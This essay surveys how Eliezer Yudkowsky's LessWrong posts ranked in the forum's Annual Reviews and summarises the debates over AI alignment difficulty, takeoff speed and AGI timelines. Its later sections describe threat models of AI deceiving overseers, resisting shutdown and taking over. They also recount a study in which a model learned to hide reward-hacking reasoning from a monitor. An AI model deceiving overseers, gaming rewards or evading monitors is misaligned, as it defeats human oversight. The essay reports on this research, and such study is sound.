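# Eliezer Yudkowsky's posts in the LessWrong Annual Reviews

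## How does the Annual Review work, and how did Yudkowsky's posts do in its first votes?

LessWrong is an internet forum about rationality (how to form accurate beliefs and act well on them) and the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, founded it in 2009, and his essays made up much of its early content. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend.

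LessWrong scores posts by karma, the total of readers' upvotes and downvotes. Its staff did not entirely trust that score. One of them, answering questions under *Voting phase of 2018 LW review* (2020), argued that exciting posts get a disproportionate share of upvotes and controversial posts a disproportionate share of comments. So since the winter of 2019 the forum has also run an Annual Review, in which users vote on which posts at least a year old have held up. Each Review is named after the year its posts were published, so the 2018 Review began in late 2019 and ended in January 2020.

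### Nomination, review and vote

For 2018, users spent two weeks nominating posts, and the 75 posts with at least two nominations went further. Users then spent a month writing reviews, which are comments that assess a post in hindsight. Some authors reviewed their own posts. Users voted during the last twelve days, and the staff used the ranking to choose essays for a best-of collection, published as the book *A Map that Reflects the Territory*. The filter later moved from nominations to reviews. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), users nominated 400 posts, and only the 121 that received at least one review went on to the final vote.

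The voting is quadratic. Each voter gets 500 points, and every further unit of strength on the same post costs one point more than the last. The first unit costs 1 point, the second 2, the nth n. A vote of strength n therefore costs

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 points.

According to *Vote in the LessWrong review!* (2024), the guide to the 2022 vote, +1 means a good post and uses 1 point, +4 means quite important and uses 10, and +9 means extremely important and uses 45. So 500 points are enough for fifty votes of 4, eleven votes of 9, or one vote of 31.

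One voter in the 2018 Review came close to that last option by casting a −30 on a single post. By the formula, that vote used 30 × 31 / 2 = 465 points and left 35 for everything else. A commenter on the results post, *2018 Review* (2020), suspected an accident and suggested that the voter might have ticked "No" and the software had inflated the vote. Others pointed out that the automatic conversion could not go beyond −6, so the voter must have meant it.

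Ben Pace of the LessWrong team had proposed the system in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (2019). He reasoned that if every vote took the same number of points, people would put all their points into a favourite post, but if each extra vote for a post took more points than the last, other posts would start to look more worthwhile. Jameson Quinn, a voting theorist, answered that quadratic voting copes badly with factions that coordinate, and gave about even odds that it was a bad idea. Later in the thread he partly came round, because LessWrong's voters were engaged and not very factional. By the 2020 Review voters could also overspend, but their votes were then scaled down. According to a commenter under *2020 Review* (2022), if someone spends 550 points, the software divides the points spent on each post by 1.1 and converts the results back into votes, so a vote of 9 becomes about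 8.6.

The rules about who could vote changed more than the way votes were counted. In the 2018 Review, only the 430 or so users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. The staff let others vote in the 2019 Review, but *2019 Review* (2021) led with the ranking from the 1,000-karma group, who made up 61 of the 88 voters. The choice of ranking made little difference to the top places that year, but it changed the winner in the 2020 Review. Among that year's 211 voters, the high-karma users put Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines first, while the full electorate preferred microCOVID, a tool for estimating Covid risk, by a wide margin. For the 2022 Review, anyone who had registered before 2021 could vote, and the staff gave extra weight to 1,000-karma users only when assembling collections. One split result is weak evidence, but it suggests that high-karma users lean towards technical AI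 posts. If so, a rule that favours these users probably helps some of Yudkowsky's posts.

Voters in the first round also knew who had written each post. The post "Affordance Widths" finished with a score of −140, and one reviewer described its author as a pariah on the site. A participant in the thread *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results* (2020) thought the post's model was basically true and doubted that an author-blind review would have scored it so low. They worried that the vote had measured prestige, although they also thought that prestige on LessWrong mostly follows truth and usefulness. If a bad reputation can lower a post's score, Yudkowsky's reputation as the site's founder could presumably have raised his. We can't tell from the 2018 totals how much of a score came from the author's reputation and how much from the post's quality.

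### The 2018 result

Yudkowsky took two of the top three places. Pace, in *2018 Review*, gave these totals for the leading posts:

| Place | Post | Author | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Embedded Agents" | Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant | 209 |
| 2 | "The Rocket Alignment Problem" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 183 |
| 3 | "Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 133 |
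| 4 | "Arguments about fast takeoff" | Paul Christiano | 98 |

Only 59 of the 430 eligible users voted, and the median post drew 17 votes. Pace estimated that a change of 10 to 15 points, which two or three voters could cause, would move a post about ten places, so he trusted the ranks only to within about ten. He thought the very top ranks were much more reliable, and the point gaps there support this. "The Rocket Alignment Problem" finished 50 points ahead of third place and "Local Validity" finished 35 ahead of fourth, so another −30 would not have closed either gap.

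The staff made two mistakes, but neither looks large enough to matter here. For the first half of the vote, the ballot listed posts from least to most nominated, and those near the top drew perhaps 15 to 30 per cent more votes. "The Rocket Alignment Problem" was among the most nominated, so the order is very unlikely to have helped it. The software also gave one free unit on every negative vote, and correcting that moved a few posts by one to three places. A commenter found a correlation of 0.36 between karma and vote total, or 0.43 without "Affordance Widths", so the vote partly matched the karma scores, but a good part of the ranking was new information.

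"Local Validity" is an essay about arguing fairly. A step in an argument is locally valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not one agrees with the argument's final conclusion. Yudkowsky starts with mathematical proofs and extends the idea to law and social norms, where he thinks that objecting to bad steps, even when they help one's own side, keeps a society together. One reviewer valued the essay for the idea that civilisation depends on people moving together away from Nash equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. Another thought the part on arguments was obviously right but the speculation about law might not be, and wished Yudkowsky had published them separately. A third found it sad that people needed to link to the essay so often.

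His third notable placing was *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018), which came eleventh among the posts not about AI. Toolbox thinkers choose from many methods according to circumstance, and tend to distrust anyone who speaks of a single best way. Law thinkers hold that a best option can exist even when no usable procedure finds it. In Yudkowsky's example, a traveller in a maze may be unable to compute the shortest route, but the direct distance from point A to point C is still never longer than the distance through point B.

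### The rocket dialogue

"The Rocket Alignment Problem" applies that second attitude to AI. It is a conversation set in a world that has aeroplanes and basic rockets but hasn't discovered calculus or Newton's physics. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, named to share its initials with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Alfonso has read news stories about spaceplanes possessed by evil spirits and wants to know what her institute is for.

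Beth has a more ordinary worry than spirits. Nobody knows where to point a rocket so that it reaches the Moon, and she is fairly sure that pointing it at the Moon won't work. Alfonso suggests the remedies an aircraft engineer would think of. He says better fins will handle the wind, but Beth doubts that wind is the problem. He asks whether she fears that the wrong people will build spaceplanes, and she answers that it makes no difference who launches if nobody can aim. When he proposes letting the pilot steer on the way, she suspects that fins that work in air may stop working higher up, so a rocket on a bad course would stay on it. These remedies correspond to three proposals in debates about AI, which are to make present-day systems more robust, keep them from bad actors, and fix problems as they show up.

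Beth's institute studies how to fire an ideal cannonball around a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere so that it circles forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to space by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so the failure to solve it reveals a gap in the theory. She calls it the "tiling positions" problem, a reference to MIRI's work on tiling agents, which are AI systems that build successors and need some reason to trust them to keep the same goals. Her other project, "logical undiscreteness", is an early, crude version of calculus that gets from a changing acceleration to a position by adding up ever smaller vectors. The name alludes to logical uncertainty, MIRI's term for the problem of reasoning about mathematical facts one hasn't yet worked out.

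The dialogue claims that MIRI studied its toy problems because they were the simplest cases in which its researchers could see that they were confused, not because it expected future AI systems to break down in just those ways. The mathematics wasn't supposed to bring certainty, either. Beth says her work is meant to get past a success rate of about zero, which is where she thinks everyone stands. She asks only that a rival plan be definite enough for someone to find the flaw, because the designer of a vague plan can always reply, "Oh, my rocket won't do that."

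Some readers got this from it. One wrote that they had thought decision theory and tiling agents were about failures MIRI foresaw in real systems, until they learned from the dialogue that these were gaps in basic theory. Another called it a good and memorable explanation by analogy. But most of the praise came from people who already sympathised, and during the review period a commenter asked to hear from the audience Yudkowsky was trying to reach. One reader who had been learning the basics of MIRI's research when the dialogue came out said it had left them *less* convinced of the work's value. They expected AI researchers to be much more competent than Alfonso.

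The one long review came from somebody who read the dialogue for the first time in January 2020, and who liked MIRI but had doubts about its approach. They thought it a solid introduction, rated it "pretty good", and did not change their opinion of MIRI. Their complaints are better than that lukewarm grade suggests:

- The setting stacks the deck. Readers know some physics, so they know that Beth is right before she has argued for anything.
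- Alfonso never gets to say "launch a few and learn from the crashes". With rockets that is a sensible plan. With AI the usual answer is that one bad failure could be the last, but the story has no room for it.
- Orbital mechanics supplies most of what a navigator needs to reach the Moon. A theory of how ideal agents reason would still leave open which goals to give an AI, and how anyone would use the theory to control it.

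In reply to the second complaint, defenders said that an analogy has to match only in the respect for which someone uses it, and that other writers had argued that AI must work the first time. That seems fair, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's suggestion that researchers might experiment on systems only slightly smarter than people. The third complaint is harder to answer, and it applies even to real rockets. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a later post from the AI company Conjecture, grants that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but adds that many other problems stood in the way.

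Richard Ngo raised a deeper objection in "Realism about Rationality", the post that drew the −30 in the same vote. He argued that people should not expect a clean mathematical theory of intelligence to exist. Orbits follow some of the tidiest laws in science. If intelligence is messier, the mathematics Beth needs may not exist, and she could study cannonballs for ever without finding it. The dialogue doesn't answer this objection, because Yudkowsky chose a world in which the missing mathematics certainly exists. One of Ngo's critics took up the point in a long review, which started from the question of which sciences turn out clean and which messy, and stood by their earlier case against him. Ngo conceded in a self-review that the post was no longer fit for purpose, partly because he, Demski and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah had meant different things by "realism".

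The dialogue succeeds as an account of what MIRI thought it was doing, which is useful because many readers had misunderstood. But it provides little evidence that alignment really does resemble rocketry before Newton. One defender made roughly this point, saying that Yudkowsky meant the analogy to illustrate his view of how well people understand alignment, and that readers remained free to dispute that view.

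### The opposition in the same vote

Yudkowsky's posts placed second and third, and "Arguments about fast takeoff" by Christiano, one of his main opponents, placed fourth. It is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky expected that period to be abrupt. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy over several years first, because somewhat weaker systems would already be very useful before the decisive ones arrived.

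Shah's "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior", which came 13th, disputes a different supporting argument. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can make all three swaps with it, collect three pennies, and leave it with what it started with. Coherence arguments generalise from such cases to show that an agent that avoids these losses must act as if it assigned every outcome a number, called a utility, and chose whatever gives the highest expected utility. Many people on LessWrong had concluded from this that a sufficiently capable AI would pursue some goal single-mindedly.

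Shah answers that the mathematics alone rules out almost no behaviour, because any behaviour maximises expected utility under some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches for ever is a perfect maximiser if the history in which it does so has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0, but nobody would call that robot goal-directed in a sense worth fearing.

Daniel Filan, whom Pace had singled out as one of the best reviewers that year, agreed that Shah had proved his main point but thought the title a little too strong. Filan counted as a coherence argument the observation that a sensible agent won't hand over unlimited money for nothing, which does imply some goal-direction. The two positions are compatible, because losing money is a mistake only for an agent that wants to keep it. The argument for dangerous AI therefore needs a further premise about what such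 systems will want, which the theorems do not supply. Filan valued the post for narrowing the range of valid arguments on this subject. Shah, reviewing his own post a year later, still stood by it and was sorry that it still mattered. He had thought the point obvious once stated, but he did not think the community believed it yet.

In another review from that round, the reviewer praised a post for starting perhaps the first actual conversation they had seen about Christiano's work between two people who disagreed deeply. Christiano had set out his ideas, someone had answered at length, and Christiano had responded. The post was almost certainly Yudkowsky's "Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal", which attacks the plan to build a strong, trustworthy AI out of many copies of weaker ones. It did not make the top ten posts on AI, but "Paul's research agenda FAQ", which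 the reviewer grouped with it and which Yudkowsky commented on, came seventh.

### 2019 and 2020

Christiano's "What failure looks like" came first for 2019, and no post by Yudkowsky reached the top fifteen. Yudkowsky's "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities", which makes the kind of argument that Shah had criticised, appeared on the forum that year, but it is unclear whether it was among the 116 posts in the final vote. For 2020, the only certain result is that neither the high-karma voters nor the full electorate ranked a post of his first.

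## What did the 2021 vote show about the MIRI conversations and "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines"?

In September 2021 Yudkowsky began a long run of text-chat debates with researchers who were more hopeful about alignment than he was. MIRI published the logs from that November, deliberately raw, and they came up for judgement a year later in the 2021 Review. Users nominated 452 posts and reviewed 149 of them, and 238 people voted, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023). The posts that Yudkowsky wrote or took a leading part in finished as follows:

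| Place | Post |
|---|---|
| 3 | "Your Cheerful Price" |
| 10 | "Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty" |
| 34 | "Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child" |
| 49 | "Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss 'Takeoff Speeds'" |
| 56 | "The Point of Trade" |
| 58 | "Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions" |
| 84 | "I'm from a parallel Earth with much higher coordination: AMA" (with Ben Pace) |
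| 94 | "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works" |
| 100 | "Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains" |
| 107 | "Soares, Tallinn, and Yudkowsky discuss AGI cognition" |

His best result was for "Your Cheerful Price", a post unrelated to AI, which suggests that people who pay friends for favours ask for the price at which the friend would feel cheerful about the job. Partway through the reviewing period it had more reviews than any other post, many from people who had used the idea. "Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child", on how to take moral demands seriously without bullying parts of oneself, also ranked above all but one of his AI posts.

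The conversations did worse as the series went on. Some, such as the one with the researcher Carl Shulman, do not appear in the results. Reader fatigue may explain part of this, since the debate with Christiano alone takes about an hour to read.

### Can a useful AI be a harmless one?

The tenth-placed post records a debate with Richard Ngo, who wrote "Realism about Rationality". It starts from Yudkowsky's view of what happens once somebody builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work). He expects only a few groups to have it for between three months and two years. After that, he thinks too many will have it, and one of them will destroy the world. He concludes that an early group must use its AGI to stop the others, a step he calls a pivotal act. His usual example is building self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs,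 the chips that AI runs on. He says he doesn't plan to do this and uses the example only to indicate how drastic the act must be.

Ngo proposed the gentler plan of having AI do alignment research faster than people can. The dispute was over whether an AI able to do that would already be dangerous.

Ngo thought AI systems could understand the world better than people do but be much less inclined to act on it. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could already do some reasoning without pursuing much of anything. He argued that evolution selected people for things quite like taking over a tribe and hardly at all for doing science, so an Einstein-level scientist should be easier to build than an Einstein-level conqueror. Training could also leave out skills that a conqueror needs. He imagined an AI that runs experiments well for a few hours or days but loses track of what it is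 doing after a month, because nobody trained it to remember for longer. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* adds that AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because the two problems have too much in common. He thinks that, for the same reason, nobody can build a system that is very good at advanced science but has no capacity to take over the world. In MIRI's summary of the debate, every pivotal act he considers workable needs a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". Nate Soares, MIRI's head at the time, compared such a plan to a laser that must refocus itself through fog and around mirrors to hit a distant target. Attempts to shut the AI down or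 redirect it are also obstacles to the plan, so the designers need one that corrects for every disturbance except those they cause themselves.

The two came closest on mathematics. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI might prove theorems at a superhuman level without being a dangerous planner, and said he would switch to that line of research at once if a machine-checkable proof could save the world. But he knew of no pivotal act that consists only of proofs. He thought science was worse because a scientist must form hypotheses about the real world, and choosing experiments is a kind of planning. Ngo replied that a system's ability to reason about its effects on the world comes in degrees. Yudkowsky thought the degree mattered less than the machinery behind the ability, and said that asking the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is asking for nearly as much as a hundred million.

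Ngo and Yudkowsky did not settle this, and Yudkowsky himself pointed out the weakest part of his case. He said he had never had much luck explaining what the red-car and blue-car problems of intelligence have in common. Instead, he asked Ngo to allow for a bias that leads people who don't know how thinking works to imagine its parts as more separable than they are. Ngo said the bias could run the other way, since people who don't know the mechanisms also lump different abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that somebody ignorant of eyes and ears would assume that anything able to see could also hear. If ignorance can mislead in both directions, it gives no reason to side with Yudkowsky, and his argument has to rest on the theory he found hard to explain.

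Ngo's forgetful scientist fairly described real systems, at least for a while. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes models that had mastered tasks of a few seconds, were working through those that take people hours, and were close to those that take a full day. Coherence over time did improve gradually. But developers wanted models to do longer tasks and kept extending how long they could work, so the safe version was temporary.

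### Abrupt or gradual?

The argument with Paul Christiano, which came 49th, was about how abrupt takeoff will be. It continued a debate that Yudkowsky began in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) recounts that Hanson expected AI to arrive as gradually as the Industrial Revolution. Christiano also expected gradual change, but his version is faster than Hanson's and easier to test. He predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, which means growth averaging about 19 per cent a year for four years before any year of 100 per cent growth.

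Paul Christiano expected a gradual takeoff because, as he had argued in "Arguments about fast takeoff", weaker AI systems would be valuable before stronger ones arrived. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly died.

He accepted that precursors would exist but denied that they would matter in proportion. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's exchange he gave three reasons:

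- A system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have 95 per cent of the ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in Go.
- The world contains thresholds. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing will wait, while one that can hide everything will strike. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes months.
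- An AI that can rewrite itself may cross the remaining distance very quickly.

Much of the debate was about chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. Christiano made the good point that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will optimise AI for it at every step, and whatever engineers optimise tends to improve smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and a modest number of genes also made them capable of physics and metallurgy. He concluded that there must be small changes in design that bring ability in many fields at once.

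That shows a jump is possible, but not that AI developers will hit one before ordinary commercial AI has transformed the economy. Yudkowsky himself described his scenario as only one model that the premises don't rule out. Christiano's side has a similar weakness, because the smooth progress of most technologies is a reason to expect smooth progress in AI only if intelligence resembles them. In the later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky counted one item as slight evidence for Christiano's view. Two weeks afterwards, he said that EfficientZero, a system reported to learn Atari games from only 100,000 frames, would flatly falsify that view if the result held up.

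Not all readers enjoyed the conversations. One had hoped for better-explained rebuttals and found Yudkowsky angry and uncharitable. Another pointed out that Christiano had hardly argued, because by the time he joined the chat, he and Yudkowsky were describing their beliefs to find something to bet on.

### A prize for a post that was hard to read

The Review's organiser also awarded money, using a ranking in which votes from users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times. "Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty" received $600, the second-highest tier. The organiser admitted that its vote total did not really belong with the others in that tier, and that the post was fairly hard to read and had few easily digestible takeaways. He rewarded it anyway for its influence, because he thought it had started some of the most important conversations in the field. A reader could agree with him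 about that and still think Yudkowsky lost the argument.

One reviewer found that Yudkowsky and Soares kept saying things in the conversations that seemed important and obviously true, but without giving readers a next step. If the arguments are right, the reviewer thought, much of what people call alignment research is not helping, and many people's jobs and funding depend on the arguments being wrong. The reviewer had spent two years investing in that community and now counted this among the biggest mistakes of their life. They thought engaging more closely with the dialogues might have prevented it. They wanted people who already accept the premises to discuss what to do next.

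The closest thing to that in the 2021 list is "Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions", which placed 58th. In it, Yudkowsky says that the situation looks "incredibly grim" and that survival depends on his being wrong about something in a helpful direction. He recommends preparing for such a surprise, for instance by building the capacity to run large alignment experiments in secret and by finding exceptional new researchers.

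A commenter told the reviewer that they had drawn the wrong lesson. The commenter argued that GPT proved fairly strong intelligence can exist without agency, so many of LessWrong's older arguments fail. But the commenter still expected trouble, because an agent that doesn't have to wait for a human will outperform a tool that does, and businesses will hand over more and more control. This makes Ngo's position look weaker as a forecast than as a claim about what is possible, since customers may still pay for agents even if someone may be able to build the harmless scientist.

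### How biological anchors produce a date

"Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines" belongs to the same series but is a scripted dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote alone. It criticises the report by Ajeya Cotra that high-karma voters had ranked first for 2020. Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. According to *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander's earlier essay on the dispute, the report gave a 10 per cent chance of "transformative" AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

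The method compares the computation needed to train such an AI with the computation developers can afford. Nobody knows how much is needed, so Cotra weighted several guesses from biology, the anchors of the title. Some are based on the computation a human brain performs and how long a stretch of work the AI must learn to plan. Another adds up the computation done by every nervous system in evolutionary history. The computation developers can afford grows as budgets rise, chips get cheaper and algorithms become more efficient. Multiplying these three factors gives effective compute, and AI becomes feasible when this reaches the amount needed for training.

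If the requirement is R, today's largest training run uses C, and effective compute multiplies by g every year, the wait in years is

t = log(R / C) / log(g).

GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train. If the target is twelve orders of magnitude (a trillion times) higher and g = 3.6, the wait from 2020 is 12 / 0.556, or about 22 years. The full model spreads R over a huge range and is more complicated in other ways, but the simple version shows how much the wait depends on g.

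### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky says the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a builder needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He argues that we can learn from biology what evolution needed, but evolution worked so differently from engineers that we can infer almost nothing from this about what engineers need. He points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

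His main historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, projected that supercomputers would match this around 2010, and expected strong AI at about that date. The hardware forecast was excellent. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow because nobody knew how to turn that much computation into a mind. Yudkowsky thinks each later forecaster corrects the previous one's choice of biological quantity but repeats the real mistake. He is also amused that Cotra's median forecast for AI was about thirty years away, because the writer Charles Platt had joked that AI forecasts always are.

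Cotra did allow for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that this rate implies a gain of roughly fifty times between 2006 and 2021, so someone with 2006 methods and fifty times the hardware should be able to match any AI system of 2021. He thought this was absurd because researchers in 2006 had no standard way to get better results by using more computation.

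The imaginary Open Philanthropy in the dialogue makes one objection that Yudkowsky partly accepts. It asks how he can be sure that the estimated date is too late if the estimate is worthless. He responds by separating two claims, that the method provides very little information about the date and that his own view of AI makes 2050 look too far off.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied three weeks later. His main correction was that the report offers a soft upper bound on how long AGI will take, and doesn't assume that developers will build it with today's methods. He also thought Moravec's predictions looked good in hindsight. That is generous, because if AGI arrives around 2030, Moravec's 22-year forecast will have been 20 years too early. When a commenter objected that evolution and human research take different paths to intelligence, Karnofsky answered that the difference doesn't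 refute a guess that the second path requires no more resources than the first. This is a reasonable defence of the upper bound, but a weaker defence of the report's 50 per cent probability by 2052, which is the number people remembered. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky's best point was that Cotra gave too much weight to scaling up existing models, and his worst was his claim about the brain's energy efficiency, which the commenter called almost certainly wrong.

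### What the voters preferred

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi wrote the only review of Yudkowsky's dialogue. The organiser paid $100 for the review because it concisely set out the mistakes Yudkowsky was attacking, which the organiser said he had struggled to extract from the post. Karnofsky's reply had nearly as much karma as the dialogue, but nobody reviewed it, so it never reached the final vote.

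Two posts by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo give a better comparison. "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" came eighth and "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year story of the near future, came ninth. Both finished about 85 places above Yudkowsky's critique on the same ballot, far more than the ten or so places that chance might explain. Kokotajlo also thought Cotra's dates were too late, but he worked within her model. He asked how likely it was that 2020's ideas would suffice for transformative AI if developers had a trillion times more computation. Someone who answers 80 per cent instead of 50 has to put some of the extra probability on the first few orders of magnitude, which developers will reach soon, so the forecast date becomes much earlier. Voters evidently did not object to short timelines. They seem to have preferred an argument they could put numbers into, though the length and manner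 of Yudkowsky's piece probably lost it votes too.

### How the forecasts have held up

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In 2026 Alexander revisited the dispute and found that her report had got most of the hard parts right. Progress since 2020 did come largely from computation, and the boom in data centres roughly followed her projections of spending and chip prices. Her big error was to assume that algorithms become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, a figure that the research group Epoch later put at about 200 per cent. Correcting this and smaller errors in the same direction raises the yearly growth in effective compute from 3.6 times to 10.7 times. With 10.7 in the formula above, the 22-year wait shrinks to less than 12 years. Another analyst, John Crox, made the same kind of correction to an updated version of Cotra's model and got an estimate of 2030.

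Cotra had warned that she had researched this part least. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate because she thought the study might overstate the trend. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard, unsolved tasks than on easy ones.

Alexander gives Yudkowsky a mixed grade. Yudkowsky had expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, and Alexander sees none so far. But Yudkowsky had also argued that either deep learning would pay off early or researchers would find something better before 2050, and the first half of that now looks right. Yudkowsky deserves a little more credit than Alexander gives him, because his test against 2006 targeted the figure for algorithms, which is the one that failed. But that figure was a measurement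 error, and with a better one, the method he considered hopeless would have given roughly the same forecast in 2020 that forecasters give now. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that the method carries almost no information. Current forecasts could still be wrong, though, and Alexander was comparing Cotra's model with other people's expectations, not with an observed date.

Yudkowsky also suspected in the dialogue that the GPT design, scaled up and trained as it was in 2021, would level off at about what one would expect of GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but developers changed the method, notably around 2024, when they began letting models compute for longer before answering. His guess about the unmodified design therefore never got a clean test, but it was a poor guide to what companies would achieve by building on that design.

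## Why did "AGI Ruin" and the leading reply to it both finish in the top three for 2022?

Yudkowsky's AI posts mostly finished well down the 2021 ranking. A year later they took the first two places. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), 333 people voted on 168 posts. His posts and the main replies to them finished as follows:

| Place | Post | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" | Yudkowsky |
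| 2 | "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" | Yudkowsky |
| 3 | "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" | Paul Christiano |
| 6 | "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects" | Yudkowsky |
| 51 | "ProjectLawful.com: Eliezer's latest story, past 1M words" | Yudkowsky |
| 77 | "Lies Told To Children" | Yudkowsky |
| 113 | "On A List of Lethalities" | Zvi Mowshowitz |
| 116 | "DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments" | Victoria Krakovna |
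| 123 | "Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures" | Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky |

Voters rated posts on importance, not on whether their conclusions were true. Someone who thought Yudkowsky was badly wrong could still consider his post the one most worth arguing with, and the voting budget easily allowed a +9 for both "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply. Some readers treated ordinary upvotes the same way. One who put humanity's chance of success at about 30 per cent upvoted "Death With Dignity" despite disagreeing with it, because they wanted people to state their beliefs openly.

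The year's focus on AI also helped. The top seven posts were all about AI, and a commenter under *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023) complained that the forum might as well declare itself a full-time AI site. But Mowshowitz's reply to Yudkowsky was also about AI, and it finished 110 places below Christiano's. Voters seem to have wanted the strongest statement of each side.

### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

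Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes 43 numbered points, which he introduces as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He assumes that readers already accept two older ideas. Orthogonality is the claim that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an AI reasons to gather resources and to stop people switching it off. One commenter objected that the post therefore takes it for granted that AGI would try to kill everyone.

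Yudkowsky's standard for success is low. He would accept an AGI that does one world-changing job with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turned out to work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Yudkowsky expects failure without the textbook, mainly because of point 3, which is that people have to get alignment right on what he calls the first critical try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but an unaligned AI able to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from this one.

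Point 4 is that developers can't solve the problem by choosing not to build AGI. As in his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky expects rivals to catch up with the leading developer within about two years. If all the big developers refrain, smaller ones will build it later, because chips keep improving and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Only a complete worldwide halt to both hardware and software progress would remove the time limit.

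Developers can practise on weaker systems in the meantime, but point 10 gives a reason to doubt that the practice will carry over. Developers train a model by running it, judging what it does and adjusting it. They can't do this with behaviour that kills them, so they have to train in safe conditions and rely on the results holding in dangerous ones.

Yudkowsky argues in point 16 that the results probably won't hold, because training an AI on a goal doesn't give it that goal. His example is evolution, which selected humans very strictly for passing on their genes and produced people who use contraception. He adds in point 15 that humans diverged from what evolution had selected for late and fast, in a burst of technology and culture. He expects that a rapid gain in an AI's abilities would break many of the conditions for its good behaviour at about the same time, so developers would face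 many new failures at once.

The points depend on each other. If developers could learn enough from tests on weak systems, the first critical try would be more like the maiden flight of a thoroughly tested aircraft. If everyone could wait, developers would have time to run those tests.

### How much can weak systems teach?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) lists 27 disagreements. He accepts that people must succeed on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a great deal before it. He accuses Yudkowsky of sliding from "we get one critical try" to "we can't learn from the others". One commenter had privately written a list of objections to "AGI Ruin" that included the same one. They also expected, like Christiano, that AI systems will try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to practise.

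Yudkowsky had already given an answer in point 13 of "AGI Ruin". He argued that if deception appears about as early as the average alignment problem, around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after the AI has a reason to hide them. Developers could try to provoke those problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to guess correctly what the problems are.

An experiment from 2025 supports part of each position. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. When they also penalised the monitored model for reasoning that was flagged, it eventually learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention. Yudkowsky had warned in point 27 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts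 that are harder to detect. But the researchers discovered the problem in a system too weak to harm them, which is the kind of learning Christiano had in mind.

### Evolution or breeding?

Christiano considers animal breeding a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because people can shape the training on purpose. He thinks that if careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, they would quite likely have produced friendly people, at least up to present levels of human ability.

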